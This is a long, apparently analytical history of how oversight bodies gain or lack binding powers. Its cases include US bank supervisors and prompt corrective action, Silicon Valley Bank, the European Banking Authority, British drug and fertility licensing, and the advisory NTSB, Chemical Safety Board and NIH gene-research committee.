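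FDIC researchers compared bank closures in the six states with the most late closures, counting a closure as late if it came after the deadline Congress later set. The OCC closed 178 of its 473 failed banks (38%) late. The rate was 17% for state authorities, many of which could close a bank before it was insolvent. In December 1989, the OCC adopted a stricter definition of insolvency without any new law. Mine inspectors had likewise written limits into their own rules that Congress had not required.

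The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 19 December 1991 took away part of this choice. Its rules on prompt corrective action, which took effect a year later, sort banks into five categories by capital. An undercapitalised bank must produce a plan to restore its capital, and its supervisor must restrict its growth and its payments to owners. The restrictions tighten as capital falls. If tangible capital drops to 2% of assets, the supervisor normally has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship. The supervisor can extend this to 270 days if the FDIC agrees, and beyond that only if both certify that the bank is viable.

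Critics called the 1991 law "arbitrary, Draconian and inflexible" and expected supervisors to use it constantly. Willardson and Brunmeier of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis found that by 2006 supervisors had issued only 43 directives under it, to 35 institutions, 17 of which later failed. Over 300 institutions had failed since the law was passed.

They give two reasons for the gap. Fraud can make an apparently sound bank insolvent too quickly for anyone to prepare a directive. When bad loans are the cause, examiners usually see them early and use other formal actions well before capital reaches the threshold. Examiners can spot bad loans in the loan files before the bank records the losses and its capital falls.

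The comparison also exaggerates the gap because it counts failures from December 1991, a year before the rules took effect. More than three-quarters of the failures happened in the first two years of the count, and supervisors could not have issued a directive in the first of those years. Only 70 failures came after 1993.

FDIC researchers estimated what the same rules would have done between 1980 and 1992 if supervisors and bankers had otherwise behaved as they did. The rules would have closed 343 of the banks that failed, about 21%, an average of 174 days earlier. They might also have closed 143 banks that survived, though many of those raised new capital within a year and might have done so sooner under the threat of closure.

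Earlier closure under the rules would have saved an estimated total of about $825 million, only about 2% of the cost of all bank failures in those years. Six large banks accounted for about 60% of that saving. Most of the losses on the 343 banks were already in their loan books by the date the rules would have required closure. Supervisors had also begun acting earlier than the rules would have required. Of the 127 late-closing banks under the FDIC, 101 had received a formal action before the closure date, on average 419 days before.

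The agency was assessing its own conduct, but the figures support its criticism of the thresholds as much as its defence of its staff. The good record of 2006 ended with the crisis that began in 2007, in which hundreds of banks failed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund, largely because it relied on capital levels.

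### What enforcement orders changed

A troubled bank may improve after an order because of the order, or because its managers were already frightened. Curry and colleagues, all FDIC staff, tried to separate these explanations using FDIC-supervised banks between 1978 and 1998. They first followed 1,212 banks that were rated 4 when they received a formal action. Two years later, 39% had a better rating, 27% were still rated 4, 9% had fallen to 5, 17% had failed, and 8% had merged or closed without the FDIC's help.

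Those figures do not show what would have happened without the orders. The researchers therefore ran a regression on banks rated 4, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The factors held constant included each bank's bad loans and capital in the previous quarter. They tested whether a bank behaved differently in the quarter of an examination that led to a formal order and in the three quarters after it. They ran the same test for examinations that lowered a bank's rating to 4, whether or not an order followed.

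One measure was how much money the bank set aside to cover bad loans. The table gives the estimated increase during the quarter of the examination, as a percentage of assets at an annual rate.

| Period | Formal order | Downgrade to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1985 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1985–1990 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 1990–1998 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

All six increases are statistically significant. The two columns are close, and in the first and last periods the difference between them could be due to chance. Most of the change seems to have come from the examination and the bad rating, whether or not an order followed.

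The effect on dividends was clearer. In the two earlier periods, banks cut dividends by a little under 0.1% of assets in the year after a formal order, but not after a downgrade. Shareholders lose money immediately when dividends stop, so it makes sense that a bank would resist cutting them until it faced an order. Orders had no consistent effect on how fast a bank grew or how much new capital it raised from investors, who had little reason to buy shares in a failing bank.

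The study dates each action from the examination rather than the order, which usually reached the bank months later. Most of the increase in loan-loss reserves therefore happened before the bank received the order. A supervisor with no legal powers might not have got the same response from the same examination. The study cannot test this, because every bank in it knew that an order was possible.

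The other difficulty is that supervisors give orders to the weakest banks, which have the most bad loans to admit to. In an appendix, the researchers tried to correct for this by estimating each bank's odds of receiving an order and adding those odds to the equation for its behaviour. The odds had no significant effect on loan-loss reserves. The researchers suggest that either the orders made no difference once the banks' weakness is taken into account, or the choice of banks had not distorted the main results. The equation includes the odds of an order but not whether the bank received one, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

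### Silicon Valley Bank, 2021 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, failed on 10 March 2023. By then its supervisors had held every power described above for decades. The bank lent to technology companies and took their deposits, most of which exceeded the insurance limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and by the morning of 10 March they had asked for about $100 billion more.

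The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision on 28 April 2023. The review dates the main warnings as follows:

- In November 2021, supervisors issued six findings on the bank's plans for meeting withdrawals.
- In May 2022, they issued three more, on its board, its risk management and its internal audit.
- In August 2022, they lowered its management rating to 3 and began preparing a memorandum of understanding.
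- In November 2022, they issued a finding on how it modelled interest-rate risk.

A supervisory finding is a written instruction to a bank to correct a fault. It ranks below a board resolution in severity, and no court will enforce it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 findings open when it failed. Supervisors had been preparing a memorandum of understanding for about seven months but had not delivered it, and it would not have been enforceable either. The bank failed sixteen months after the first of these findings, and supervisors never issued a formal order.

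Prompt corrective action did not help, because the bank's reported capital was well above the thresholds. The rules let the bank exclude most of the fall in the value of its bonds from that figure. FDIC researchers had warned about the same weakness in 1997, when the hidden losses were on loans.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review. It mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also found that supervisors had been slow to escalate problems. Staff described pressure in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing conclusions. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that the review was the work of a single board member and called for an independent review.

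A faster order might not have saved the bank. By November 2022 the bonds had already lost much of their value, and an order to sell them would have forced the bank to admit the loss. An order in late 2021 would have had a better chance, but supervisors had not yet recognised how serious the problem was and still rated the bank as satisfactory.

### Limiting supervisory findings

In October 2025 the FDIC and the OCC proposed a rule to narrow what examiners can object to. It would define an unsafe practice mainly by its likely harm to a bank's finances. Examiners could issue a finding only for a breach of law or a practice that threatened material financial harm, and weak procedures or poor documentation would not be enough. In November the Federal Reserve, where Bowman had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, published similar instructions to its examiners.

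Supporters of these changes also cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors had 31 findings open but did not issue one on interest-rate risk until four months before the bank failed. They argue that fewer findings would leave supervisors more time for the risks that cause banks to fail. Another argument concerns fairness. Randal Quarles, who held the same post before Barr, said in a 2020 speech that discretionary supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". Much of this supervision happens in private, and a bank that disagrees with an examiner may not want to say so publicly.

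Barr, who remained on the board, warned that examiners would now wait until the damage was visible. Poor management usually appears before financial losses. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners issued findings on governance ten months before the bank failed. The legal scholar Jeremy Kress had described earlier restrictions as part of a "war on supervision".

Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) quote both Quarles and Kress in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, and argue that supervision has never been just a check on whether banks obey the rules. They describe it as a compromise between fixed rules and open-ended government power that each generation renegotiates. This explains why the dispute keeps returning, but it does not settle how much harm an examiner should have to show. The 1980s and Silicon Valley Bank suggest that supervisors act too late if they wait for losses to appear in a bank's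 accounts. The 31 findings suggest that a long list of warnings can also be ineffective if nobody separates the urgent ones from the rest.

### Europe's committee and its successor

The European Union had no common bank supervisor in the early 2000s, although banks operated across member states' borders. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which brought together national supervisors, began work on 1 January 2004. It advised the European Commission and issued non-binding guidelines for national authorities.

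The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed how little this achieved when a bank with branches in several countries got into trouble. In February 2009 a group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, recommended replacing the committee with an authority that could bind national supervisors. The European Union adopted the law creating the European Banking Authority on 24 November 2010, 800 days after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The authority took over 38 days later, on 1 January 2011, exactly seven years after the committee was founded.

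The new authority's binding powers are narrow. It can settle disputes between national supervisors. It can also give them instructions in an emergency, but only after the member states' governments have declared one. If a national supervisor breaks European law, the authority can recommend a remedy. If the supervisor still refuses after the Commission issues a formal opinion, the authority can in some cases give orders directly to the bank. It cannot make decisions that interfere with how a government spends its money, which limits what it can do about a failing bank that needs a rescue.

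National supervisors also hold the votes on the authority's main board. In April 2019 they rejected a proposal to find that the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken European law in their handling of Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had moved vast sums of suspicious money. Unlike the committee it replaced, the authority had a procedure for making a binding finding, but colleagues of the supervisors under investigation decided whether to make one.

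In November 2014 the European Central Bank, rather than the European Banking Authority, became the direct supervisor of the biggest banks in the countries that use the euro, with authority to license them, fine them and remove their managers. The European Banking Authority continued to write common standards, which become binding only when the European Commission adopts them.

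## British medicines and fertility committees, 1961 to 1991

Britain set up a voluntary committee to review new medicines in 1963 and another to license fertility treatment and embryo research in 1985. Companies and clinics submitted to them although no law required it, and statutory licensing followed in both fields. The wait from founding to binding powers was about eight years for medicines and six and a half for fertility treatment, compared with 49 years for British railway inspectors and 42 for American mine inspectors. Thalidomide, a sedative that injured thousands of unborn children, prompted the medicines law, but the fertility law was passed without a comparable disaster.

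| | Medicines | Fertility treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary body created | June 1963 (at work from early 1964) | March 1985 |
| Law passed | 25 October 1968 | 1 November 1990 |
| Licensing in force | 1 September 1971 | August 1991 |
| Founding-to-power | 8 years 3 months | 6 years 5 months |
| Harm-to-law | 6 years 11 months | No prompting harm |
| Law-to-force | 2 years 10 months | 9 months |

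Both waits ended in replacement.

### Thalidomide and the voluntary committee

British doctors widely prescribed thalidomide between 1958 and 1961, according to *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*. Its sellers presented it as an entirely safe treatment for morning sickness. Taken in the first three months of pregnancy, it could cause missing or shortened limbs and damage the baby's eyes, ears and internal organs. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of children born with malformations at 10,000 or more worldwide. The drug left the British market on 2 December 1961, according to Jarrett's *Sixty years on* (2021).

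Officials had wanted stricter drug laws before the thalidomide disaster. Lord Newton, a former junior health minister, told the Lords in July 1968 that the Ministry of Health had consulted on tighter controls ten years earlier. He said thalidomide "clinched the matter" (Hansard, 1968).

The first result was a voluntary scheme. A sub-committee of the government's medical advisers, led by Lord Cohen, recommended one by a majority. Two members, Sir Hugh Linstead and Mr Grosset, dissented because they thought it would not meet the need. On 4 April 1963 the government sided with the majority. It told the Lords that it was already reviewing the law on drugs, but that legislation was "bound to take time" and action on safety should not wait for it (Hansard, 1963).

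The Committee on Safety of Drugs began work at the start of 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh professor. Its members were unpaid and mostly practising doctors, and it had a small full-time staff. A company with a new drug sent in details of the drug's chemistry and the results of safety tests. The committee first considered whether the drug was safe enough to try on patients, and later whether the trial results justified selling it. It also collected reports of harm from drugs already in use.

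### Why drug companies cooperated

The companies had agreed to submit their new products and accept the committee's decisions. In *Living with Drugs*, a 1966 magazine column, Wilson attributed this to self-interest. If the scheme broke down, the alternative was legislation, which was "the last thing they want".

This explains why no company wanted to be the first to defy the committee. But the government had announced in 1963 that it was working towards a law, so cooperation could at best delay or soften it.

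Companies also gained a more immediate benefit, quick decisions. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970) reported that the committee took less than three months on average to decide whether a drug could go on sale, and called this far faster than any comparable system abroad. Most of the staff doctors had worked in industry. If they saw a problem, they telephoned the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting and sending an official letter. The committee formally rejected few drugs, because a company that could not produce enough evidence usually withdrew its application. A count of refusals would therefore understate the committee's influence.

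There is less evidence that the committee kept patients safe. The Spectator said in 1970 that the committee had not made one important mistake, but it had then been working for less than seven years. Thalidomide had been in use in Britain for about three years before doctors established the harm it did, so a bad decision from the late 1960s might not yet have been discovered.

Some of the committee's work, such as giving doctors an expert opinion on new findings, needed no legal powers. By 1966 researchers had found that mestranol, an ingredient of many contraceptive pills, could damage the livers of rats given very high doses for very long periods. The committee advised that this was not enough reason to stop women taking the pill, since rat livers are known to be prone to such reactions, and it recommended long-term studies.

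### Why the government still wanted a law

In its report for 1965, the committee said that the lack of legal powers had not hampered it because manufacturers had cooperated, but that legislation should make the arrangements permanent. Kenneth Robinson, the Minister of Health, cited this when he opened the Commons debate in 1968, according to Hansard's *Medicines Bill*.

Speaking for the government in the Lords, Lord Kennet gave two further reasons for legislation. He said Britain was one of the few technically advanced countries without statutory controls, which caused problems in talks with other countries. He also said ministers felt safer with a statute in reserve because of "one or two fringe firms". Newton replied that he had not known about these firms, and Kennet did not name them, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. But a voluntary scheme is weakest with the least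 willing companies, as the railway inspectors had found.

As well as safety, the bill covered whether medicines worked and how well companies made them, and it required advertisements to match the terms of the licence.

The Spectator saw little need for the change and asked why anyone should "monkey about" with a flexible and efficient system at considerable cost. Maurice Macmillan, speaking for the opposition, supported the bill's aims but noticed how often Robinson promised to use his wide powers gently. He said that Parliament was enacting the powers, and that the present minister's intentions would not bind later ministers. A similar concern could apply to the voluntary committee, whose informality owed much to Dunlop and might not have continued under a successor.

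### What the Medicines Act changed

The *Medicines Act 1968* became law on 25 October 1968. From 1 September 1971 a company needed a licence to market a new medicine, according to Hansard's *Medicines Act 1968*. It also needed a certificate before testing a drug on patients.

Ministers became the licensing authority, and the expert committees continued to advise. Lord Sainsbury, who had chaired an inquiry into the drug industry, accepted that ministers should issue licences. But he wanted an independent commission with its own powers over matters such as advertising, partly because he thought doctors would trust it more. The government replied that powers of legal compulsion should stay with ministers, who answered to Parliament. Dunlop's successors, like the American reactor committee, could therefore advise the licensing authority but not overrule it.

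The act did give the experts a part in every refusal on medical grounds. The steps, as Robinson described them, were:

1. If officials doubted an application, they had to consult the expert committee before refusing it on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy.
2. If the committee was inclined to advise against a licence, it first had to let the company put its case.
3. If the committee still advised refusal, the company had 28 days to ask for the Medicines Commission, a separate advisory body, to consider its objections.
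4. If ministers then wanted to depart from the advice, the company could have a further hearing.

Ministers could grant a licence without consulting the committee. The procedure protected companies from mistaken refusals much better than it protected patients from mistaken approvals.

The act also did little about medicines already on sale, which received "licences of right". Ministers could suspend or revoke a licence, but thousands of old drugs, including the hormone pregnancy test Primodos, stayed in use without further review, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. In 1975, in response to a European directive, the health department set up a committee to assess the old drugs. The committee finished in 1990, 22 years after the act. The early railway laws had left a similar gap between new lines and old ones.

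### Why Congress was faster

President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments on 10 October 1962, according to Hamburg's *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*. That was 312 days after thalidomide left the British market. Britain's own law came 2,519 days after the drug's withdrawal.

Part of the difference between Britain and the United States is that the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), could already refuse a new drug on safety grounds, according to Global Health NOW. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed thalidomide, noticed reports of adverse effects from Germany. Because the drug was meant for morning sickness, she asked the company to show that it was safe in pregnancy, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The company withdrew its application after the link to birth defects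 became clear.

Wilson thought it very unlikely that any control system of the time would have kept thalidomide off the market, because nobody was thinking of drugs as a cause of birth defects. Kelsey's review is strong evidence against him, because she could withhold approval until the company supplied the evidence, without having to predict the injuries.

Her power did not, however, extend to clinical trials. While the application was pending, the company gave the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients in what it called trials, and the FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects linked to it. The amendments introduced controls on clinical trials and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

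Congress also had a bill ready. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun investigating the drug industry before the disaster, but his proposals attracted little support until he took the thalidomide story to the press in July 1962. Congress therefore took 312 days to extend an existing regulator's powers using proposals already before it. Britain had no such regulator, and it had no bill until Robinson presented the Medicines Bill on 2 February 1968, according to Hansard (1968). The bill became law 266 days later, so nearly nine-tenths of the British interval between harm and law passed before Parliament had a bill to vote on.

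### Fertility treatment and the Warnock report

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. The technique also let scientists study human embryos in a laboratory, which some people thought was always wrong.

In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It took evidence from around 300 expert individuals and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a statutory body that would license both research and treatment. The Medical Research Council, which funds British medical research, welcomed the report, as did the British Medical Association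 and the Church of England. The Catholic Church, anti-abortion groups and many politicians opposed it.

Opponents of embryo research nearly succeeded in banning it. A bill from the MP Enoch Powell would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient, and would have required a minister's authority for each fertilisation. It passed its second reading in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66. Peter Braude, a scientist whose research would have become illegal, helped organise the resistance and described it in the Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* Researchers wrote briefings for MPs and sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night as amendments came up. MPs who supported them made long speeches until the bill ran out of time.

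### Licensing as the alternative to a ban

In March 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority. They intended it as an interim measure until the government legislated, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. They had begun planning it before Powell's bill, so it was not simply a reaction to the vote. Clinics and researchers applied to it for licences, and its members normally visited a centre before deciding. The system cost only £82,000 in 1985–86, according to Hansard (1986).

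The licences had no legal force, but researchers had good reason to want them, since a scandal at an unlicensed laboratory would have helped the campaign for a ban. It is hard to tell how strict the authority was, because refusals are difficult to count. In 1999 the Royal College agreed to destroy the unsuccessful applications in its files.

Drug companies had accepted a voluntary committee partly to hold off a licensing law, but embryo researchers wanted one because Parliament might otherwise have banned their work. The government consulted on a statutory authority in December 1986, and 70% of the responses supported one similar to the one Warnock had proposed. In 1987 the government published a white paper setting out its plans for legislation. The voluntary body was renamed the Interim Licensing Authority in December 1988.

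Parliament remained divided until the final debates. Around that time, doctors at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first births after genetic testing of embryos, a technique that had depended on embryo research. Braude considered this a key factor, because the case for such testing was "hard to vote against". The act of November 1990 made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work in August 1991.

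Braude was a campaigner, and the trust that published his account grew out of the campaign. But *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of clinic staff, also describes the new authority as crucial to getting the act passed, because it made scientists answerable to the public.

The pressure for the fertility law came from a moral dispute that both sides wanted Parliament to settle. Physical safety was not the main issue, and Braude said the act contained little about the care of patients. Most safety reviewers have no similar dispute to help them gain binding powers.

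### Did the voluntary stage delay the laws?

Robinson told the Commons that a medicines bill introduced four years earlier, without the committee's experience, would have been "a less good Bill". He had an interest in defending the delay, since his own government was responsible for part of it. But according to The Spectator, he had attacked the voluntary scheme when it was first proposed, which makes his praise somewhat more credible. He planned to have the same staff serve the licensing authority and the expert committees, and to keep informal contact with companies.

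The committee probably made the delay easier to tolerate, because ministers would have been under more pressure to hurry if new drugs had gone on sale unreviewed throughout the 1960s. It did not start the delay, since the government had said before the committee existed that a law would take time. Having a committee already at work also reduced the harm done in the nearly three years between the act and the first licences.

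For embryo research, the delay changed what kind of law Parliament passed. In early 1985 a majority of MPs backed Powell's bill, which would have banned the research. By 1990 the voluntary authority had been inspecting and licensing centres for five years, and MPs could see roughly what a statutory version would do. Whether they were right to wait depends partly on whether embryo research is wrong, since people who thought so saw it continue for those five years.

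Both voluntary bodies were also set up in the expectation of a law, unlike the American committee on gene research, which stayed advisory. The wait still disadvantaged some of the people born during it. The HFEA's register of treatments begins in 1991, and the authority has no records of earlier treatments, according to its *Regulating fertility treatment*. Adults conceived before then with donated eggs or sperm therefore cannot use the register to learn about their donors.

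## Review bodies that stayed advisory

Most of the review bodies described so far eventually gained binding powers or gave way to a body that had them. The history of three American bodies suggests that this does not always happen, even after serious harm in a reviewer's field. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated accidents since 1967 but still cannot order safety changes. The Chemical Safety Board, which Congress created in 1990, also lacks this power, and in 2026 it was at risk of losing its funding. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which reviewed genetic research, gained some authority after a patient died in 1999 but had lost its reviewing role by 2019.

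### The right to an answer

Congress first gave a federal department the job of investigating air crashes in 1926. In 1967 it created the NTSB to investigate accidents in all forms of transport, and placed it within the new Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress took the board out of the department but gave it no power to regulate. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress separated the two because it reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of every other agency.

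The NTSB does make binding decisions when it hears appeals from pilots, mechanics and airlines against Federal Aviation Administration penalties, and from mariners against Coast Guard penalties. It can overturn these penalties, but it cannot penalise anyone for ignoring its recommendations.

The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) main source of legal influence is the Secretary of Transportation's duty to reply to its recommendations. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the board to post its recommendations and the replies in a free online database. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on airline recommendations that the department has refused or not finished carrying out, and explain any missed deadlines. These duties do not apply to companies. The NTSB only asks recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent.

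Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with little variation in between. This steadiness suggests that each figure covers every recommendation closed up to that year, in which case one bad year would barely change it.

Cheap changes, which most companies would agree to, also count the same toward the 82% as expensive ones. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard, after part of its tail control came apart in flight. A small lock ring was missing. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring each time, and the board closed the matter in April 2026, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

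The rate leaves out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with a reply that the NTSB considered unacceptable.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Open with an unacceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
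| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Others in the Department of Transportation | 8 | 0 | 14 |

The FAA has the worst record in the table for closed recommendations, though one year is a small sample. *Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation by the Arnolt Center, reported that over 25 years, nearly a quarter of the board's recommendations to the FAA were either closed as unacceptable or replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

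Advice can work quickly when the danger is obvious. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations on 7 March about the gap between helicopters and landing aircraft, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The full investigation produced 50 recommendations in January 2026. Six months later the board's chairwoman was still pressing for action (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

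### Train control, 1969 to 2020

On 20 August 1969 two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) describes it as the first accident the board investigated that train control would have prevented. The modern version, positive train control, automatically slows or stops a train that is about to hit another train, is speeding, or is entering a work zone or a wrongly set switch.

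The board's first recommendation, in 1970, was much more modest. If Congress gave the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the railway regulator, more authority, the FRA was to study whether it was feasible to require automatic control where passenger trains had to meet. The FRA did the research and decided that the system would cost too much. The NTSB then closed the recommendation as "acceptable action", according to *PTC’s 50th Anniversary?* (Schanoes, 2019), a column by a former railway manager. The recommendation therefore presumably counts towards the 82%, even though it led to no equipment.

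Schanoes uses this episode to dispute the NTSB's claim that it had been calling for positive train control for 50 years. He adds that satellite positioning was not readily available to civilians until the 1990s, so the modern system could not have prevented the earlier accidents. He is right about the 1970 recommendation, but in 1971 the NTSB asked the FRA to require continuous automatic speed control on all passenger trains, and noted that a 1970 law had given the FRA the authority to do so. Speed control did not depend on satellites, and according to Schanoes, the railway and its successor later installed it on the Darien branch without waiting for an order.

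From 1971, a regulator had the power to require train control, which the investigators lacked, but it did not impose a national requirement. The board kept recommending train control, to the freight railway CSX after a 1996 collision near Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people, and to Canadian National after a 2005 head-on collision in Mississippi killed four crew members.

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran into a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people and injuring 102. The commuter train's driver had been texting, according to an NTSB statement reposted by Metroforensics (2018). The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law 34 days later, on 16 October. It required positive train control by the end of 2015 on lines with regular passenger services or certain poisonous cargoes. The NTSB's *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015) places the law "in the aftermath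 of the Chatsworth tragedy", but the act also covered other subjects, so Congress had probably prepared much of it before the collision.

Congress legislated faster than Parliament had after Armagh. The law came 34 days after Chatsworth, but just over 39 years after Darien. The railways were slow to carry it out, and Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2020. On 29 December 2020, 12 years after the law, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536 required route miles.

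Congress made train control a binding requirement and the FRA certified each railway's system, but the NTSB remained advisory. Between 1969 and 2019, it had investigated 154 accidents that train control could have prevented, and almost 300 people died in them (NTSB, 2021). This record suggests that repeated harm is not enough to bring an investigator binding powers.

The episode did not make the FRA noticeably more receptive to NTSB recommendations either. The agency has acted on only five of 81, according to a journalism centre's count reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

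### The Chemical Safety Board, 1990 to 2026

Congress authorised the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in 1990 and modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board. Congress was frustrated that existing agencies were not investigating major chemical accidents properly, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The board did not begin work until January 1998. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million.

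After an accident, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration mainly look for broken rules, while the board looks for causes that may not break any rule, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance. The board has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, and companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of them.

A company can also ignore the board completely. In April 2021 an explosion at a resin factory in Columbus, Ohio, killed one worker and put eight in hospital. The board sent five recommendations to the owner, Yenkin-Majestic, in December 2023 and wrote again in February 2026, but got no response. On 1 September 2026 the company pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the explosion. The board wrote again nine days later and still got no answer, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety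 action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion*.

Some of the CSB's advice needs a regulator to act. Three chemical and fuel sites in Texas and Philadelphia caught fire in 2019. Workers could not safely reach the valves that would have cut off the fuel, and some of the fires burned for more than a month. In 2024 the board published a study on valves that workers can close from a distance. *CSB urges chemical plants to expand remote isolation equipment use*, in Processing Magazine, describes a later video in which the board's director of recommendations was still calling for federal rules to require these valves.

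On 26 May 2026, a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. An inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, according to ABC13's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). The Chemical Safety Board opened an investigation within a day. President Trump had already proposed eliminating the board's funding, arguing that it duplicated the EPA's work. A House bill would have cut its budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*.

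A House committee then backed $14 million for the board, though both chambers and the President still had to agree, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The disaster may have helped the board keep its funding, but an advisory body that has to defend its existence is poorly placed to ask for the power to give orders.

### Gene research and grant conditions, 1974 to 2019

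The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, soon after scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The committee could only advise, but NIH required recipients of its research grants to follow its safety guidelines, so a university that broke them could lose federal money. Companies without federal funding could legally ignore the guidelines, although some chose to follow them.

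Grant conditions bind only those who accept the grant. A funding agency can write them quickly because it does not have to wait for legislation, but they may not reach the most determined or best-funded private laboratory. The power to impose the sanction also belonged to NIH, not to the committee.

The NIH committee's work came to include gene transfer, in which doctors put new genes into patients. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. The committee received "enhanced oversight authority" afterwards, according to the medical writer Melinda Young, but it did not become a regulator. The Food and Drug Administration could already stop a dangerous trial, so there was less need for a second body with that power.

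NIH later reduced the committee's role in two steps. In March 2016, after advice from the Institute of Medicine, NIH (2016) changed the criteria for which trials the committee would review in depth and discuss in public. In August 2018 it proposed ending the committee's review of individual trials, and it did so 252 days later, in April 2019. It also stopped registering new trials and collecting safety reports on old ones. NIH (2019) said the aim was to reduce reporting that duplicated other regulation.

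The committee became the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, with a wider brief to advise on new biotechnologies. NIH presented the change as a return towards the committee's original purpose as an open forum on science, safety and ethics. Researchers kept their other duties under the guidelines, according to Marshall University's *April 2019 Amendment of the NIH Guidelines* (2019).

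The harm of 1999 strengthened the committee only for a time. Because the committee's authority came from an agency's guidelines, the agency could remove that authority without a vote in Congress. Patients still had a regulator with binding power, but they lost a public review independent of that regulator's judgement.

### The case for advisory investigators

Advisory status can be a deliberate choice. An investigator needs people to explain what went wrong, including those who made mistakes, and a mechanic may speak more freely to someone who cannot fine him or close his workplace. Marty Cohen, a public health specialist at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that Chemical Safety Board investigators are "not trying to lay blame and cite companies".

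This protection is incomplete, because other agencies can punish people over the same accident. Yenkin-Majestic faced criminal charges while the board was asking for its cooperation. A company in that position has good reason to say little to anyone, whatever powers the investigator has. It is also hard to measure how much more witnesses tell an advisory body than one with binding powers.

The second argument is that an investigator that does not regulate can criticise the agency that does, and this is easier to support with examples. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. The NTSB mainly blamed Boeing but also found that the FAA's ineffective checks on the company had contributed. In 2026 the Chemical Safety Board called the EPA's plan to weaken its accident-prevention rules "a significant step backwards".

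If the NTSB had approved Boeing's factory procedures itself, it would have been investigating its own decision. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict over Fermi-1. An advisory body has fewer decisions of its own to defend, but it can still have a conflict. The NTSB grades the replies to its own recommendations, and it graded the FRA's decision to do nothing about train control as acceptable.

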